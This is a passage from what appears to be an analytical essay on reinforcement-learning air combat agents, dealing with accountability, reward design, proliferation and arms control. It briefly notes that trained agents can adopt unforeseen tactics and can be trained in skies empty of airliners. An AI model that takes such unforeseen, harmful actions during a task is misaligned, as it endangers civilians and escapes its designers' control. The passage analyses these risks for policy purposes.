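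Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent uses a tactic nobody foresaw. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who could not have foreseen what an agent did may not be guilty of one, although the state remains responsible for its armed forces. An outcome-only reward could make such surprises more common because it gives the agent more freedom, but no air combat study has measured whether it does. Handcrafted rewards have not prevented such surprises, as Dive and Chase showed.

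Designers can't escape responsibility by saying they only rewarded winning, because they also chose the training conditions. If they knew that airliners cross the combat area, they chose to leave them out when they trained the agent in an empty sky. Outcome-only training still involves human judgement, but it lacks the readable record of that judgement that a handcrafted reward function provides. Developers would have to document the rest of the training more carefully to make up for this.

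### Does it make capable agents easier to build?

Existing work suggests that a small team without tactical experts could now train an agent that wins simulated fights. Zhang's method is openly published, uses a standard algorithm, and does not need pilots to help design a reward. Open simulators such as BVR Sim are available for training, and Greco built dogfighting agents for a master's thesis.

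Dropping the handcrafted reward does little to help a team without pilots build an air combat agent, because the team can easily copy an existing reward. Pope and colleagues published their reward formulas, which contain misprints, and Lu and Chen reused them in a different project. The Dota 2 and Generals.io experiments suggest that training with a handcrafted reward would also need less computing than training with an outcome-only reward, so a group with few processors has a reason to keep the handcrafted terms.

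Training only on wins and losses mainly helps a team that has plenty of computing power and a good simulator but few air combat experts. This could be a large technology company or a state with a young air force. Such a team would still need accurate data on missiles and radars, which governments keep secret. A copied handcrafted reward can carry over some knowledge from real pilots, but an agent that learns only from results depends entirely on the simulator's accuracy.

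Flight testing is a larger obstacle. The X-62A team needed a specially modified jet, safety pilots and a long series of test flights before its dogfights. Anyone using a published algorithm would still need an aircraft, a test range and engineers who can find out why a policy fails in the air. For fighters, these requirements do far more than the choice of reward to limit the technology to states and their contractors.

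Crashing a small drone costs far less than losing a fighter. The Delft team trained many policies before one succeeded in flight, but a well-organised armed group could afford that many failures. The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to reach armed groups and criminal organisations, which is more plausible for drones the size of the Delft interceptor than for aircraft like the F-16.

Export rules offer only partial protection. The ICRC notes that the Arms Trade Treaty applies to trade in autonomous weapons, but because the treaty covers weapons transfers, it does little to control published papers or free simulators. In September, Türkiye insisted that the experts' report must not restrict legitimate research or require states to share source code or training data. Openness has drawbacks and benefits for both sides of the debate. Public code helps newcomers train agents, but it also lets outside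 researchers look for weaknesses in those agents, which they cannot do with Centaur or the agents on the X-62A.
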